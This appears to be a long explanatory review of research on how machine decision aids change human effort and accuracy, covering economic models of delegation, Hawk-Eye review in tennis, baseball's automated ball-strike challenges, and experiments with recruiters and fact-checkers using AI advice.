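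Athey and colleagues prove that a more reliable machine always helps the employer if the employer gets little enough from the manager's favourite, or if effort does not respond too strongly to the machine. As in the backstop example, a better machine can do harm in this model only if the manager alone would succeed more than half the time. Weakening a machine is therefore worth considering only when the people working with it are good at the job and likely to put in less effort when it improves.

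Even then, the employer in this example does best with either no machine or the most reliable one available, because the payoff is U-shaped. A moderately weak machine can be best if effort stops suddenly, as it did in Aouad and colleagues' model once the tool was more than 70% reliable. If the manager stops at the same point, with α = 0.8 and the machine in charge, the employer gets 0.94 from a machine that works 70% of the time and 0.71 from one that works 71% of the time. The employer then does best with the 70% machine unless one that works more than 94% of the time is available.

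An employer who does this will be tempted to switch to a better machine once the manager has done the work, and a manager who expects the switch won't do it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar problem with bosses. Subordinates wouldn't believe a boss who promised not to supervise them, but a boss with too many subordinates can't supervise them all closely. They find that some overload is always best because it convinces subordinates that their initiative will count. Athey and colleagues suggest that an employer might forgo extensive training data for the machine, which would be harder to reverse than turning down a setting.

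*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument with the roles reversed: a person supervises a strategic AI system. If the person knows enough to intervene, the system has less reason to gather information. The person might get the system to gather more information by staying uninformed, but would then be less able to oversee it.

### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has the final say and whether the employer wants the best system available.

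| | Employer wants a better machine | Employer wants a worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is almost perfectly reliable and has little bias, so human effort hardly matters. Unreliable AI suits an employer when staff want different things from the firm but their effort is still useful if the machine finds nothing. The employer gives the machine the final say because its decisions serve the firm's interests better, and makes it less reliable than it could be so that people keep making an effort.

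When a machine is fairly weak and staff mostly want what the firm wants, the employer should improve the machine (augmentation AI) if staff effort responds little to its quality. If effort responds strongly, the employer may prefer a machine whose choices the staff dislike (antagonistic AI).

In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) reports how Susan Athey applied these categories to hiring. If managers prefer applicants who look like them, an AI system trained on their past decisions will probably learn the same preference, and the managers will be happy to accept its choices. A system trained to avoid that bias may annoy them into reading every application to argue for the person they wanted. They would then work harder, but the bias would remain. Letting the system overrule them would reduce the bias but leave them unmotivated.

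This example also shows that a machine can be antagonistic without being biased against the firm. The effort conditions depend on how much the manager likes the machine's choice, and a biased manager may like an unbiased machine's choice least.

### A less accurate machine can also stop people copying it

Qi and Wang cite a 2025 model by Guan and colleagues in which the most accurate machine may not maximize overall performance, because of how people respond to it. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model in which the person keeps the final say and does not choose how hard to work. The person and the machine each have some evidence about which of two answers is right, and the machine gives its assessment before the person decides.

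The person wants to be right but also cares whether the machine is right. They may get more blame for being wrong when the machine is right, and more credit for being right when the machine is wrong, than when both have the same outcome. Either motive is enough to produce the result.

In their example, one of two answers is right 60% of the time, and the person's own evidence is right 80% of the time. Payoffs that fit the example are 1 for being right, −1 for being wrong together with the machine, and −3 for being wrong alone. When the machine is less than 75% accurate but still accurate enough for the person to use, the person does best to choose the less common answer only if the machine and their own evidence both point to it. With a machine just under 75% accurate, this gives the right decision 81% of the time. Once the machine is more than 75% accurate, the person does best to copy it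 every time, and the share of right decisions falls to 75%. The share returns to 81% only when the machine is 81% accurate.

The person copies the machine to avoid blame. Suppose the machine is 75% accurate and chooses the less common answer, while the person's evidence points to the other one. The person's answer is then twice as likely to be right as the machine's. But disagreeing carries a one-in-three chance of losing 3, so agreeing and disagreeing have the same expected payoff of −1/3. If the machine is any more accurate, agreeing has the higher expected payoff.

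The share of right decisions can drop similarly when the person becomes more expert. Someone who mainly wants credit for being right on their own may start ignoring the machine altogether after becoming slightly more accurate. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's example, this again lowers the share of right decisions from 81% to 75%.

Weakening the machine helps here because the person starts using evidence they already had. Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest keeping the machine as it is and changing the penalty for errors or the reward for being right. If the person faced no greater penalty for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with the machine, and earned no extra reward for being right alone, a more accurate machine would never cause a drop.

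### If effort does more than gather information

In Athey and colleagues' basic model, a machine either identifies the applicants correctly or finds nothing, so the manager never has to catch an error. Suppose instead that the machine always names someone, is right 60% of the time, and gives no sign of when it is wrong, and that a wrong choice is worth nothing to either side. If the machine has the final say, nothing the manager finds can change the outcome, so the manager's effort is zero, compared with 0.4 in the basic model, and the employer gets 0.600. If the manager has the final say, effort is still 0.7 and the employer still gets 0.740. The case for leaving a person in charge is therefore much stronger when the machine's errors can't be told apart from its correct choices.

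The model also assumes that nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where everyone knows what counts as bad behaviour, such as tax evasion or embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. A machine may therefore increase an inspector's effort if it checks whether they completed every step, but reduce it if it finds the answer before they do.

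Being in charge can also reduce a person's effort. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already knows of an option that benefits the subordinate but harms the boss. In the hiring example, the manager might have a friend who would be worth 0.7 to the manager but would harm the firm. A manager in charge can always hire the friend, so investigating adds at most 0.3, and effort is 0.3. If the machine has the final say, the friend won't be hired, and effort is 0.4. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out such options beforehand or giving someone a veto.

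### If people mind being overruled

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested Aghion and Tirole's model in a laboratory, with people in both roles. The player who started with authority could hand it over to the other before either made any effort. Each player then paid for a chance to learn what the available projects were worth. Whoever had authority chose a project, and the other player could only recommend one.

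People worked harder when they had authority, as the model predicts, but the difference was larger than predicted. Those with authority made more effort than would have maximized their earnings. Between 30% and 50% of those without authority made no effort, although a small effort cost very little and was almost always worthwhile. If 40% of managers in the hiring example made no effort when a machine had the final say, and the rest still made an effort of 0.4, the employer's payoff would fall from 0.728 to 0.677.

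People also handed over authority only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. Those who handed it over and were then overruled were less likely to do so again. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regret, since someone who makes no effort can't find a good project and then see another person reject it. The experiment involved only human partners, and people may feel differently about a machine.

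Disliking being overruled can raise or lower a manager's effort. If the manager loses an extra 0.5 when they find a favourite and the machine rejects it, effort under the machine falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the manager instead loses 0.5 whenever the machine has identified the applicants and they haven't, effort rises to 0.7, as high as if the manager had the final say. The umpires in Almog and colleagues' study are closer to the second case, because a correction reveals their mistake in public.

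Pride can also lead people to reject a machine's advice when they keep the final say. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog 2025), 220 people each classified 50 blurred images and could switch to an AI system's answer after giving their own. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI system with the average. They switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate, although the comparison did not affect their pay. In the hiring model, a manager who has found nobody always accepts the machine's suggestion, but in practice, a manager who is embarrassed to accept it might leave the job empty.

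### If people can improve the machine

The manager in this model can search for applicants but can't make the machine more reliable. Suppose the manager could raise its reliability from 60% to 70% by helping its developers understand past failures. The improvement would be worth 0.044 per hire to the employer if the machine has the final say, and 0.025 if the manager does. It would be worth about the same to the manager in both cases (0.015 and 0.016). Moving the final say to the machine makes the manager's search less valuable, but in this example it makes effort spent improving the machine more valuable to the employer.

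The manager may not want to help improve the machine. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who can be overruled benefits from a better-informed boss only if β exceeds the subordinate's own chance of success. In the example, β is 0.5 and the manager succeeds 40% of the time under the machine, so the manager gains a little from a better machine. If β were 0.3, the manager would do better not to help.

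A manager who still has the final say has more to lose if the machine improves. When the machine is 60% reliable, the employer does best to leave the final say with the manager, but at 70% the machine should have it. That switch cuts the manager's payoff from 0.545 to 0.395 per hire. A manager who expects this has a reason to withhold the knowledge that would improve the machine.

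## What did umpires do once a machine could overrule them?

The earlier models predict that umpires who care only about the final ruling will have less reason to concentrate once a machine can correct them. Tennis allows an unusually good test of this, because Hawk-Eye was recording where balls landed before players could use it to challenge a call. At some tournaments in 2005 and 2006, commentators could use its replays on television, but the replays could not change a ruling. Almog and colleagues compared officials' mistakes at those tournaments with their mistakes at tournaments where Hawk-Eye decided challenged calls.

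### Working out what officials had called

The comparison covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. Almog and colleagues left out clay courts, where officials could already check the mark the ball left.

Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, so the study treated its measurements as the truth. The measurements do not include the officials' calls, so the study inferred them from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have wrongly called it in. If every shot landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, an official must have wrongly called it out. For matches with review, the study also used records of challenges to recover the original calls, since a mistake that Hawk-Eye had corrected would otherwise look like a good call. A check against recordings of 43 matches showed that this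 step had linked 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

A call counted as close if the ball landed within 100 mm of the line, about one and a half times the width of a ball. Only 3.5% of bounces were that close, which left 2,622 close calls without review and 14,190 with it.

### A shift towards calling balls in

Officials got about 14% of close calls wrong without review. The rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a relative drop of about 8%, after adjusting for the ball's speed and distance from the line, the score and the type of match. The margin of error runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5 points, so it isn't clear that officials became more accurate, but a large decline in accuracy is unlikely.

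The kinds of mistake officials made changed more clearly. When a ball landed less than 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" 25.0% of the time without review and 33.5% with it, a 34% increase. When a ball landed less than 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by an estimated 4.1 percentage points. Of all balls within 20 mm of the line, officials called 42.8% "in" without review and 49.0% with it.

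The fall just inside the line could be chance. But Almog and colleagues also compared the rise just outside the line with the average change for balls up to 40 mm inside it, and found a gap of 14.5 points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. When they used only the tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the gap shrank to 10.2 points. That gap could plausibly be chance, which would produce one as large 15% of the time, partly because the restriction excluded half the tournaments.

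The raw figures for all close calls show how the officials' response combined with Hawk-Eye's corrections.

| Per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Officials' mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes that Hawk-Eye then corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Mistakes that affected play fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per hundred close calls. Hawk-Eye's corrections account for about 3.4 of that fall and the change in officials' first calls for the other 1.4.

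The change in officials' first calls is a benefit only if the two kinds of mistake do similar harm. Almog and colleagues calculate that it makes review less valuable if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. Suppose a tournament pays $50,000 to have Hawk-Eye on one court for a week with 625 close calls, and puts the harm from a wrong "in" call at $4,000 and from a wrong "out" call at $400. If officials had gone on calling as before, review would have reduced the harm by about $52,000, more than its price. With the calls they actually made, it reduces the harm by about $46,000, which is less than its price.

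### Why officials preferred one mistake to the other

Officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls, even though these were more likely to be publicly reversed. Players' challenges led Hawk-Eye to correct 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Officials probably cared more about how unpleasant a reversal would be than how likely it was. Reversing an "in" call usually settles the point, whereas reversing an "out" call can lead to a dispute over whether to replay it.

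Calls later in the same match fit this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials became more likely to call the next very close balls in, by 11.5 percentage points more than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. After it reversed an "in" call, they became more likely to call such balls out, by 6.7 points more than after an upheld "in" call, though this result is less certain. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

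Umpires might have called more balls in even if they were not worried about embarrassment. Hawk-Eye can almost completely correct a wrong "in" call, but not a wrong "out" call that has stopped a rally, so it makes sense to leave a doubtful ball in play when Hawk-Eye can correct the call. The data cannot separate this motive from embarrassment. A leading official told Almog and colleagues that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

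### Estimating the cost of being overruled

A 2025 version of the study used a model of attention to estimate how much officials disliked each kind of mistake. In the model, concentrating takes effort, so officials concentrate only as hard as their dislike of a mistake justifies. Being overruled makes a mistake more unpleasant. The study estimated that officials minded wrong "out" calls 37% more once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. An official who had minded wrong "in" and "out" calls equally would then stop a rally only when at least 58% sure that the ball was out.

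The November 2026 version drops this model in favour of the calculation of harms above, but its raw figures can show how such an estimate works. In a standard model of this type, the burden of attention is proportional to the information it provides. The cost that officials attach to each mistake, measured against that burden, then follows from how often their calls are right:

cost of a wrong "out" call = ln(share of "in" calls that were really in ÷ share of "out" calls that were really in)

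cost of a wrong "in" call = ln(share of "out" calls that were really out ÷ share of "in" calls that were really out)

If an official hates wrong "out" calls, very few of the balls they call out will really be in, so the first ratio will be large. The table assumes that half of all close balls landed out.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| "In" calls that were really in | 88.1% | 87.6% |
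| "Out" calls that were really in | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Implied cost of a wrong "out" call | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Implied cost of a wrong "in" call | 1.96 | 1.95 |

On these figures, officials behaved as if a wrong "out" call had become 13% worse, while a wrong "in" call was about as bad as before. The 2025 estimate points in the same direction but is much larger, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is set up.

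Only about 22% of wrong "out" calls led to a reversal. For wrong "out" calls to become 13% worse for the official on average, a reversed call must have been about 1.6 times as bad for the official as one that stood. For a 37% increase, it would have to be 2.7 times as bad.

Hawk-Eye corrected about 28% of officials' mistakes, so if officials had cared only about mistakes that stood, a mistake would have mattered 28% less to them on average. The same model predicts that they would then have concentrated less, and their error rate on close calls would have risen from 14% to about 21%. The actual rate was 12.5%, which is strong evidence against simple free-riding, in which people leave the work to the machine because it will fix their mistakes.

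### How far the tennis result reaches

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of effort, because trying harder may not help an official judge a ball that is too fast to see properly. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h. On other shots, the mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%, as extra concentration would produce, although the estimate is only narrowly distinguishable from chance. The mistake rate on serves did not change overall, but officials did better on serves that landed 20 to 100 mm from the line and worse on those within 20 mm, where the rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. That increase is the study's best sign of free-riding, but officials could also have been trying just as hard and become too reluctant to call a serve out.

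The threat of public embarrassment may have kept officials careful, and a system that corrected mistakes privately would remove that threat. Hawk-Eye was also almost never wrong, so officials couldn't blame the machine when it overruled them. People who work with a less reliable machine may dismiss its corrections.

Hawk-Eye also left most mistakes uncorrected, because players didn't challenge them. If it had corrected every mistake on a close call, officials would have had only the reversal itself and the harm that a correction can't undo to worry about. They might then have relaxed, or they might have become more anxious about reversals. The study can't show whether officials would have responded differently to a panel of people with the same power to overrule them.

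### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball, the top professional league in North America, gave a machine the final say over some calls in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call immediately, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which tracks pitches with cameras, decides whether it was right. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds.

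The league had tested versions of ABS since July 2019, including one that called every pitch. The league chose challenges partly because people liked them better. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a history of the system, reports a survey in which 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

In the first regular season, players made 10,557 challenges and ABS overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That is a little over two reversals a game. The 54% is a poor measure of umpires' accuracy, because players challenge the calls they think are wrong.

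Walk and strikeout totals are no better as a measure, because players changed their behaviour too. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, told the Associated Press that batters had become more selective about when to swing and pitchers were throwing more aggressively into the zone. More walks could mean that umpires were calling a smaller zone or that batters were waiting for better pitches.

### A new strike zone in the same year

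Comparing umpires' calls with the official zone in 2025 and 2026 is also misleading, because the league changed the zone when it introduced challenges. The old zone was a three-dimensional space above home plate, with a top and bottom that depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league also began publishing each pitch's position at the middle of the plate instead of the front. A dropping pitch is lower by the time it reaches the middle, so an umpire who judged the same pitches the same way in both years would appear to have changed.

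In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by measuring every season the same way. They took 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 24 August 2026. They used each older pitch's speed and acceleration to calculate where it was at the middle of the plate, then measured its distance from the edges of the 2026 zone. They restored the umpire's original call wherever ABS had overturned it.

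They then separated two things that a simple accuracy rate mixes together: where an umpire switches from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. Leaving aside their adjustments for the game situation and other factors, the probability that an umpire calls a strike is

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ)),

where d is how far inside the zone the pitch was, in inches. The umpire's own boundary lies α inches outside the official one. The other number, σ, measures how blurred that boundary is. If σ is 1, an umpire calls a strike 73% of the time when the pitch is an inch inside the umpire's boundary. If σ is 0.8, the figure is 78%. An umpire who stopped concentrating should have a more blurred boundary, so σ is the closest thing in these data to a measure of care.

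In 2026 the umpires' boundary moved inwards, towards the machine's zone, by more than expected from the trend since 2015. The shift was largest at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter, and only the top edge stayed within the range expected from the trend. The blur kept shrinking in line with its existing trend. Umpires therefore changed which close pitches they called strikes, but Lee and colleagues found no sign that they were looking less carefully.

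Mistakes within three inches of the edge show the same pattern. The table gives three of the six types of pitch they studied.

| | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

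For fastballs near the edge of the strike zone, the overall mistake rate fell from 27.1% to 19.9%, almost entirely because umpires called fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. For changeups, a slower pitch meant to deceive the batter, they also called more balls on pitches inside the zone. Similarly, when tennis officials began calling more shots in, they made more mistakes on shots that were out.

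Using one zone for every season removes the measurement problem, but it can't show why umpires changed their calls. They may have feared being overruled, or they may have learned the new zone. The official width did not change, so the new definition explains a shift at the sides less easily than a shift at the bottom. It could still have affected calls at the sides, because the old rule counted a pitch that crossed any part of the plate, and the new one counts only its position at the middle. Every umpire also started under the new system at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

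### Which corrections umpires responded to

Lee and colleagues looked at what umpires did after individual challenges. All the calls come from 2026, so the change of zone doesn't affect the comparison. When ABS turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone for the rest of that game, mostly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. When it turned a strike into a ball, the umpire seemed to call a smaller zone, but this could have been chance. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game. The estimates are too rough to rule out a small lasting effect, but the changes look more like a reaction to a recent embarrassment than like learning where the zone is.

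The risk of a challenge also depended on the call. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, fielding teams challenged 31% to 65% of wrongly called balls, while batting teams challenged only 19% to 30% of wrongly called strikes. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals would therefore lean slightly towards calling strikes. Umpires did lean that way in 2026, but they had leaned much further before challenges were allowed, so this may be an old habit. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, provides better evidence. According to Almog and colleagues, it shows that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when challenges put more pressure on one kind of call than the other.

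Umpires kept some older habits after machine review began. They had long called a larger strike zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and a smaller one when the batter had two strikes and no balls. They still did so in 2026, although the zone was smaller in both situations. Differences in how umpires treated individual players narrowed more. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for the season's best players, tended to get a smaller zone than other batters, but most of that advantage then disappeared.

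### Players took over the catching

Under the challenge system, players have to notice the umpire's mistakes within a second or so. The Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, called this "a new muscle for players to learn". Some learned it much better than others. The Associated Press reported that catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. J.T. Realmuto, the Philadelphia catcher, won 81%. Cincinnati gained about 17 runs over the season from challenges by both sides in its games, and Cleveland lost about 13.

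Players missed many mistakes they could have corrected. The challenge rates above mean that batting teams let at least 70% of wrongly called strikes stand, even when the pitch missed the zone by an inch or more. Lee and colleagues found that players' decisions followed the information available to them at the time much more closely than the pitch's exact position. Saving challenges for later seems to explain little of this, because teams with one challenge left used it almost as readily as teams with two. The machine measured pitches almost perfectly, but it corrected only the mistakes that a player suspected.

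### When the machine calls every pitch

South Korea's top league, the KBO, has used ABS to call every pitch since 2024. Its umpires no longer make a first call, so nobody can measure how their care on that call has changed. Fukai (2026), in *Lee & Ko*, summarises Kichang Lee and JeongGil Ko's study of 1.2 million Korean pitches, which compares human calls with the ABS calls that replaced them. When umpires made the calls, a pitch at the edge of the zone was 17 percentage points less likely to be called a strike with two strikes and no balls than with no strikes and no balls. Under ABS the difference was 0.3 points, which could be chance. Full automation removed this habit immediately, whereas in America it persisted through a season of challenges.

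In the KBO, the machine rules on every pitch, so a team that sees its output can now also work out exactly where the machine's strike zone lies. Lee and colleagues describe teams passing this information from the dugout to players on the field, using hand signals or a numbered board that divides the zone into nine squares. American teams can learn much less because ABS announces a ruling only on the four or so pitches a game that somebody challenges.

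## Do people check less when they can override a better machine?

In the tennis and baseball systems, nobody could overturn the machine's ruling. In most research on people working with AI, the machine only advises, and the person keeps the final say. This research is relevant to machines that make the final decision only to the extent that people stop overriding the advice, because someone who accepts every recommendation without looking has in effect given the machine the final say. That isn't true of someone who still overrides a quarter of the recommendations.

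In the earlier hiring example, a machine's advice reduced the manager's effort even when the manager stayed in charge. Researchers can test this by giving people machines of different quality and recording how hard the people work.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answer for every applicant. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

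He randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with a system that was right about 75% of the time, with one right about 85% of the time, or with a nearly perfect one that reported the test result. The instructions gave each system's accuracy. Recruiters reviewed four applications alone and eight more with their group's AI, if it had one, learning after each whether they had been right. They received no feedback on the other 32 applications. The results come from those 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

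| | No AI | Worse AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent 38% less time on each application than recruiters with the worse one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, which could easily be chance. The clear effect is that the worse AI slowed people down. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks did not clearly differ between groups, so those with the worse AI probably spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

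Dell'Acqua's own model doesn't quite predict this. In the model, a worker can either follow the machine or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. As with Aouad and colleagues' unreliable tool, the worker stops making the effort once the machine is good enough, so a better machine can lead to worse decisions. But a worker with no machine always makes the effort, so in the model no machine can make people work harder than they would alone. Recruiters with the worse AI did work harder than they would have alone. One possible reason is that a doubtful recommendation adds work, because a recruiter who disagrees with it has to decide whether the recommendation or their own judgment is wrong.

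The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 using the recruiter's stated confidence, with the highest scores for decisions that were both confident and right. Recruiters averaged about 7.4 with the worse AI and 7.2 with the better one, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

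The worse AI helped experienced recruiters more than less experienced ones. It raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points for experienced recruiters and by 0.4 for the less experienced. With the nearly perfect AI, the gains were 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people relying more on their own judgement, which is useful when the machine is often wrong and harmful when it is almost always right.

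### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that both groups of recruiters should be compared with the AI working alone. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself and 74% of the time with a recruiter in charge. The worse AI was right 75% of the time with or without a recruiter. On these figures, an employer who wanted correct decisions should have let the better AI decide alone. Collins concludes that, if anything, the recruiters relied on the AI too little.

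A recruiter can only say yes or no, so every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, and overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged online listings with an AI system's advice, sorts decisions into four outcomes that separate the overrides that correct mistakes from those that create them. Dell'Acqua did not publish figures for these four outcomes, but they can be calculated from the share of recommendations followed and the share of decisions that were correct.

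| Per 100 applications | Worse AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, recruiter followed it | 52 | 67 |
| AI right, recruiter overrode it | 23 | 18 |
| AI wrong, recruiter overrode it | 24 | 8 |
| AI wrong, recruiter followed it | 1 | 7 |

Recruiters were right in about half of their overrides with the worse AI, but in only 30% with the better one. Those with the better AI missed more of its mistakes, as the phrase "asleep at the wheel" suggests, but they lost more accuracy by overriding it when it was right.

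The table is only a rough guide, because the published shares are statistical estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters. Taken literally, they imply that recruiters caught 24 of the worse AI's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe when recruiters got 72% of decisions right on their own. Collins's objection uses only the overall accuracy of each AI system with and without a recruiter, so it doesn't depend on this breakdown.

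His objection is strongest for a task like this one, where a single test score determines who was right. Dell'Acqua points out that real applicants use websites to tailor their CVs to get past automated screening. A recruiter who notices this tailoring adds something the experiment could not reward.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". If the wording made recruiters relax, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it less favourably. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear.

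### Passing on only the doubtful cases

An employer can also let the machine decide some cases and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues designed their fact-checking experiment to find out which cases each should decide. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Beside each statement they saw a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading AI model at the time. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

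People spent about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. They were also less likely to click the search link or to report using an outside source.

Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost as often as the machine alone was (73.3%), though they did better than the machine on some cases and worse on others.

| Probability shown that the statement is true | Machine alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
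|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The best rule is to let the machine decide whenever it is more likely to be right than a person who has seen its prediction. In these data, that means whenever the probability is below 33% or above 69%. A second group of 2,000 people tried several arrangements, judging 40 statements each. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the machine decided as zero.

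| Who decides | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without the prediction | 68.9% | 48 |
| Person, with the prediction | 72.3% | 45 |
| Machine | 73.3% | 0 |
| Machine if sure, otherwise person without the prediction | 74.7% | 16 |
| Machine if sure, otherwise person with the prediction | 74.9% | 20 |

Dividing the cases gave the most accurate results and took less than half as much human time as having people decide every case. Showing people the prediction on the doubtful cases barely helped, since a probability near 50% gives them little information.

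In Athey and colleagues' model and in Dell'Acqua's, an employer can do better by giving people less precise advice, because they then work harder. Agarwal and colleagues found no such benefit. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. If people see the exact figures, they are right about 76% of the time. If they see only the average, 52.5%, they work harder, because people take the most time when the probability is near that level, but they are right only about 63% of the time. The lost information matters far more than the extra effort. Less precise advice would help only if effort fell much more steeply as the probability moved closer to 0% or 100%.

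The effort that people saved would not have helped much either. When they saw the predictions, they spent 8% less time and clicked the search link 11% less, but the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The drop was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements that the machine rated less than 25% likely to be true.

Most of the avoidable mistakes came from people trusting their own evidence too much. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to stop giving the machine too little weight would raise it by 0.1. Their earlier study found the opposite for radiologists, who judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals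 may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves.

They also predicted the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own with web search. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, the best arrangement would pass 14% of statements to people, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. It would be right 86.7% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than the model alone. Having people decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%, so a general right to override would do more harm than good on this task. The prediction assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, but they might treat an 80% from a famously capable model differently from an 80% from an older one.

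### Complacency, automation bias and the lumberjack effect

Psychologists studied how people check machines long before these experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed that work and brought together complacency and bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately.

Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely than its failures warrant. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. Automation bias means making errors because of what a machine did or did not indicate. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. An umpire with a device like Cyclops would make an error of omission by missing a long serve because the device didn't beep, and an error of commission by calling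 a good serve out because it did.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training, instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias. They concluded that both problems depend on how people direct their attention, so neither is just a mistaken belief about the machine.

More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found this pattern, and found that the harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. A person working with such a machine has less reason to work out their own answer, even if they keep the final say.

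The effect concerns how much the machine does, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters all had the same kind of help, which differed only in accuracy. Poor performance after a failure also doesn't necessarily mean that people were watching carelessly. Bainbridge's operators, for example, might notice an alarm at once and still struggle to take over.

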